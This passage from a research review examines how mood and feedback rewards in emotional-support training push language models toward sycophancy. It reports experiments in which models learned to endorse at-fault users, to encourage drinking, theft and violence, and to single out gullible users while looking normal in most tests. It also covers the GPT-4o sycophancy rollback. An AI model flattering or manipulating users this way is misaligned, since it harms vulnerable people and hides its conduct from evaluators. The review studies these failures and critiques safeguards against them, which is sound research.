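Here z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, with 50 percent at 0. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the model is more willing to endorse. The original model endorsed 61 percent of not-at-fault posters and 34 percent of at-fault ones, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. A model that endorsed 74 and 48 percent would have the same d′ but a c of −0.30.

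Training produced this second pattern. As the share of validation-seekers rose from 0 to 50 percent, c fell by 0.46 or 0.69, depending on the judge, while d′ rose slightly. The model distinguished the two groups as well as before but applied a lower threshold to both.

By contrast, when the model could see each user's goal during training, it endorsed at least 96 percent of posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed other at-fault posters less often than the original model did. Seeing users' goals did not make the model's endorsements depend more on whether posters were at fault.

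Zhang and colleagues still found the effect when they replaced the mood score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rater saw neither the user's profile nor the mood score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Increasing the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50 percent added 13.1 points to endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty, compared with 17.4 under the mood reward. The rater could read the users' pleased reactions, so its ratings probably reflected their preference for validation. Neither reward raised endorsement without validation-seekers, so the evidence supports the argument only where its first premise holds.

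The experiment also shows how agreement spreads to users who don't want it. During training, the model's endorsement of simulated users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71 to 92 percent. These users' opening messages gave only weak clues to what they wanted. The model also rarely challenged anyone, so GRPO seldom had a challenging reply to reward.

Published models provide weaker evidence, because each differs from its original version in data, reward and algorithm. Of six usable models trained for empathy with reinforcement learning, five were more likely than their original versions to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Endorsement rose by 3.1 or 5.6 points for RLVER's GRPO model, depending on the judge, and from 30 to 64 percent for Kardia-R1, according to one judge. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that two particular models would show the effect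 under both judges, but only one did.

Common tests could miss uncritical agreement. On SycophancyEval, which mostly tests whether a model changes factual answers to please the user, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original.

These results come mainly from one small model and one family of simulated users. A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, also endorsed more at-fault posters after training with 50 percent validation-seekers, but its endorsement rate also rose in one run without any validation-seekers. Zhang and colleagues tested only single replies, and no real users took part in training.

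*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER's models in 480 conversations with simulated users who manipulate, escalate or press for unconditional validation. The PPO-trained model that thinks before replying had a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained model, but did not measurably improve at tracking the user's emotional state. A high final score with a user who demands validation could mean either that the model handled the pressure well or that it gave in.

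### Evidence from other kinds of training

In one simulation from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated users tell a chatbot that they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as using drugs or stealing, and give positive feedback if it supported them. Although the chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training, within a few rounds it learned to encourage violence, substance abuse and theft, and offered advice on how to do it.

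The training signal was a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, not a change in mood. The simulated users were designed to prefer harmful support, so the experiment could not test whether real users prefer it. It does show that earlier safety training may not withstand a reward that favors harmful agreement.

In another version, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful support, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize these users and encourage only them, while still giving others appropriate advice. This resembles what Zhang and colleagues found when the model had access to users' goals. Whether a model targets particular users or agrees more with everyone seems to depend on how visible users' wishes are. Targeting is harder to detect because most test conversations look normal.

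ChatGPT also became more sycophantic after a change in its rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

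OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The ratings again differ from a mood reward, because people rate replies for many reasons, including accuracy. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including the use of memory, and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

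Models can also become more sycophantic even when their training uses no reward. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. On questions about facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four tests was below 9.

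The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated an incorrect belief. To check whether any retraining would have this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

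This training signal differs most from a mood reward because it includes no user reaction. The results still matter for emotional support, since a mood reward may favor warm replies and people seeking support are often sad. If warmer replies also agree with users more, the reward could increase sycophancy even when simulated users don't prefer to hear that they are right.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy arises mainly early in training, when a model learns from large amounts of text and then imitates example answers, and less from later training on people's preferences. The experiment with validation-seekers is consistent with this, because the original Qwen model already endorsed a third of the at-fault posters and the mood reward increased that share. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained model with its original version before attributing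 sycophancy to the reward.

### How agreement affects people

The premise that people like agreement has good support, although the main evidence doesn't concern mood. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the last experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed the person's actions in half of the conversations and disapproved of them in the other half.

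On a 7-point scale, people the chatbot had endorsed rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship than the others did. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. In letters to the other person, 50 percent of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others.

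Cheng and colleagues support the first two premises by showing that people prefer agreement and that it harms a relationship outside the conversation, where a mood reward can't measure the harm. They did not train a model, so their study doesn't directly show what a reward teaches. They left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. The word "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated intention to return, not to a measured habit.

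In one of the other experiments, a warm, humanlike style did not change how much endorsement affected people's judgments. The effect depended on whether the reply approved of the action. A support system could therefore be warm without having this effect, provided its training separates warmth from endorsement.

Not everyone enjoys agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found positive feelings about sycophancy in about 10 percent of the user discussions it examined and serious concern in about 9 percent. If simulated users more often resembled the concerned group, a reward for improving users' mood could discourage agreement.

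Professionals see a use for both agreement and challenge. Clinicians in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) were divided about chatbots that affirm a client's views. One thought the client in the example needed validation. Others said constant agreement doesn't challenge a person's thinking, or linked it to avoidance. Several thought agreement was a problem when the conversation never moved beyond it, and one recommended challenging the client later. Their views fit the pattern in crisis counseling, where helpful conversations included more discussion of what people had already said but also moved forward.

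Acknowledging distress can even make matters worse if it keeps attention on the problem. *What Users Cannot See* cites research on co-rumination, in which supportive talk keeps the focus negative and reinforces a person's interpretation of events. Such a conversation may feel good because the listener is attentive.

Challenging a belief is more urgent when the user has delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined 1,200 turns from conversations with six language models. It attributes the harm mainly to repeatedly accepting the user's premise, not to validation or tone, because each unchallenged turn makes it harder to intervene later. However, longer runs of emotional validation were also correlated with less safety intervention (about −0.33).

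These findings make it plausible that relief and lasting benefit sometimes diverge, but they don't show how often. Help seekers in ESConv rated their distress at the end of the chat, and Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions right after the conversation, so neither study can show whether people who felt better were still better off a week later. To find out, researchers would need to measure mood after the conversation, follow the same people for weeks, and check whether that mood predicts their later distress, relationships or behavior.

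### Testing the safeguards on a harmful plan

Researchers have proposed several features that could keep a mood reward from encouraging sycophancy. A single case helps compare them. Suppose someone who has been sober for six months has had a terrible week. They write that they are going to drink tonight and want to hear that they've earned it. A system could give one of two replies:

- Approving: "You've earned it. Enjoy yourself tonight!"
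- Challenging: "What an awful week. I don't think drinking will make tomorrow easier, though. Who could you call first?"

Both replies are kind, but only the first endorses the plan.

PEGE and SUPPORTER both favor comfort early in a conversation and encouragement later. The clinicians' comments support acknowledging feelings before challenging a belief, but neither schedule ever calls for a challenge. Encouragement in the later stage can easily become encouragement to drink. SUPPORTER's mood rewards increasingly favor positive wording as the conversation goes on, so the approving reply would probably gain an advantage. Waiting to challenge the person is also risky here, because they plan to drink tonight.

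The approving reply answers the message directly and stays on topic. A coherence reward from a classifier trained to detect replies from unrelated conversations would therefore have no basis for penalizing it. A second reward can restrain sycophancy if it measures something that sycophantic replies lack, such as correctness or safety, and has enough weight. OpenAI's account suggests that its primary reward did this until other signals weakened its influence.

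A penalty aimed at sycophancy can also miss. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes the reward

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, emotional similarity − 0.3)

where emotional similarity compares the tone of the user's message with that of the reply. The paper offers the numbers as a theoretical baseline. If the challenging reply has a similarity of 0.8 because it acknowledges the awful week, it loses 0.05. If the cheerful approving reply has a similarity of 0.2, it loses nothing. The formula penalizes sharing the user's mood, but the danger in this case comes from sharing the user's judgment.

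RLVER gave its simulated users varied hidden aims to stop a model from succeeding by praising everyone. But Zhang and colleagues used this design in their experiment, and the standard mix of users still increased the model's endorsement of users. In the drinking case, the person's hidden aim is approval, so the approving reply would raise the simulated mood. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding more users who reward the model for challenging them, which might help by lowering the average reward for agreeing. Revealing the person's aim to the model would probably make the drinking case worse, because when Zhang and colleagues revealed users' aims, their model endorsed nearly everyone who wanted validation.

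A simulator could instead separate what the person wants, which is permission to drink, from what would serve them, which is staying sober. If the reward depended on what would serve them, the challenging reply could score higher even though it disappoints them. This would no longer be purely a mood reward, and somebody would have to decide what serves the person.

Written criteria can address agreement directly only if they mention it. In the experiment on validation-seekers, the goal-blind rating covered whole conversations but included no rule about agreement, and endorsement still rose. CARE's changing criteria would favor the challenging reply only if the model that writes them included the danger of relapse. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* itself warns that an adaptive reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends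 monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

*FIGS* (2026) comes closer to what the case requires. This evaluation method scores a conversation separately on sycophancy, with seven rules, and validation, with three. The sycophancy scale covers whether the system keeps, revises or abandons a position for good reasons. The validation scale covers whether it acknowledges what the user said without inventing concerns or overriding the user's decisions. The challenging reply can score well on both if it leaves the choice with the user.

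Developers could turn such scores into a reward, but mood might still outweigh them. Suppose the two replies receive these invented scores.

| Reply | Mood | Avoids sycophancy | Acknowledges the user | Average of the two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Challenging | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the reward combines mood with the average of the criteria, the approving reply gets the higher reward once mood has more than about 43 percent of the weight. A stricter rule would give no reward to any reply that endorses a harmful plan, however pleased the user is, but it would depend on a judge recognizing such replies. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of training, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

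Zhang and colleagues also tried penalizing endorsement, with unreliable results. One penalty, which applied when the user was at fault, eliminated endorsement in one training run, reduced it in another and failed in a third. They don't recommend any of their penalties as a solution.
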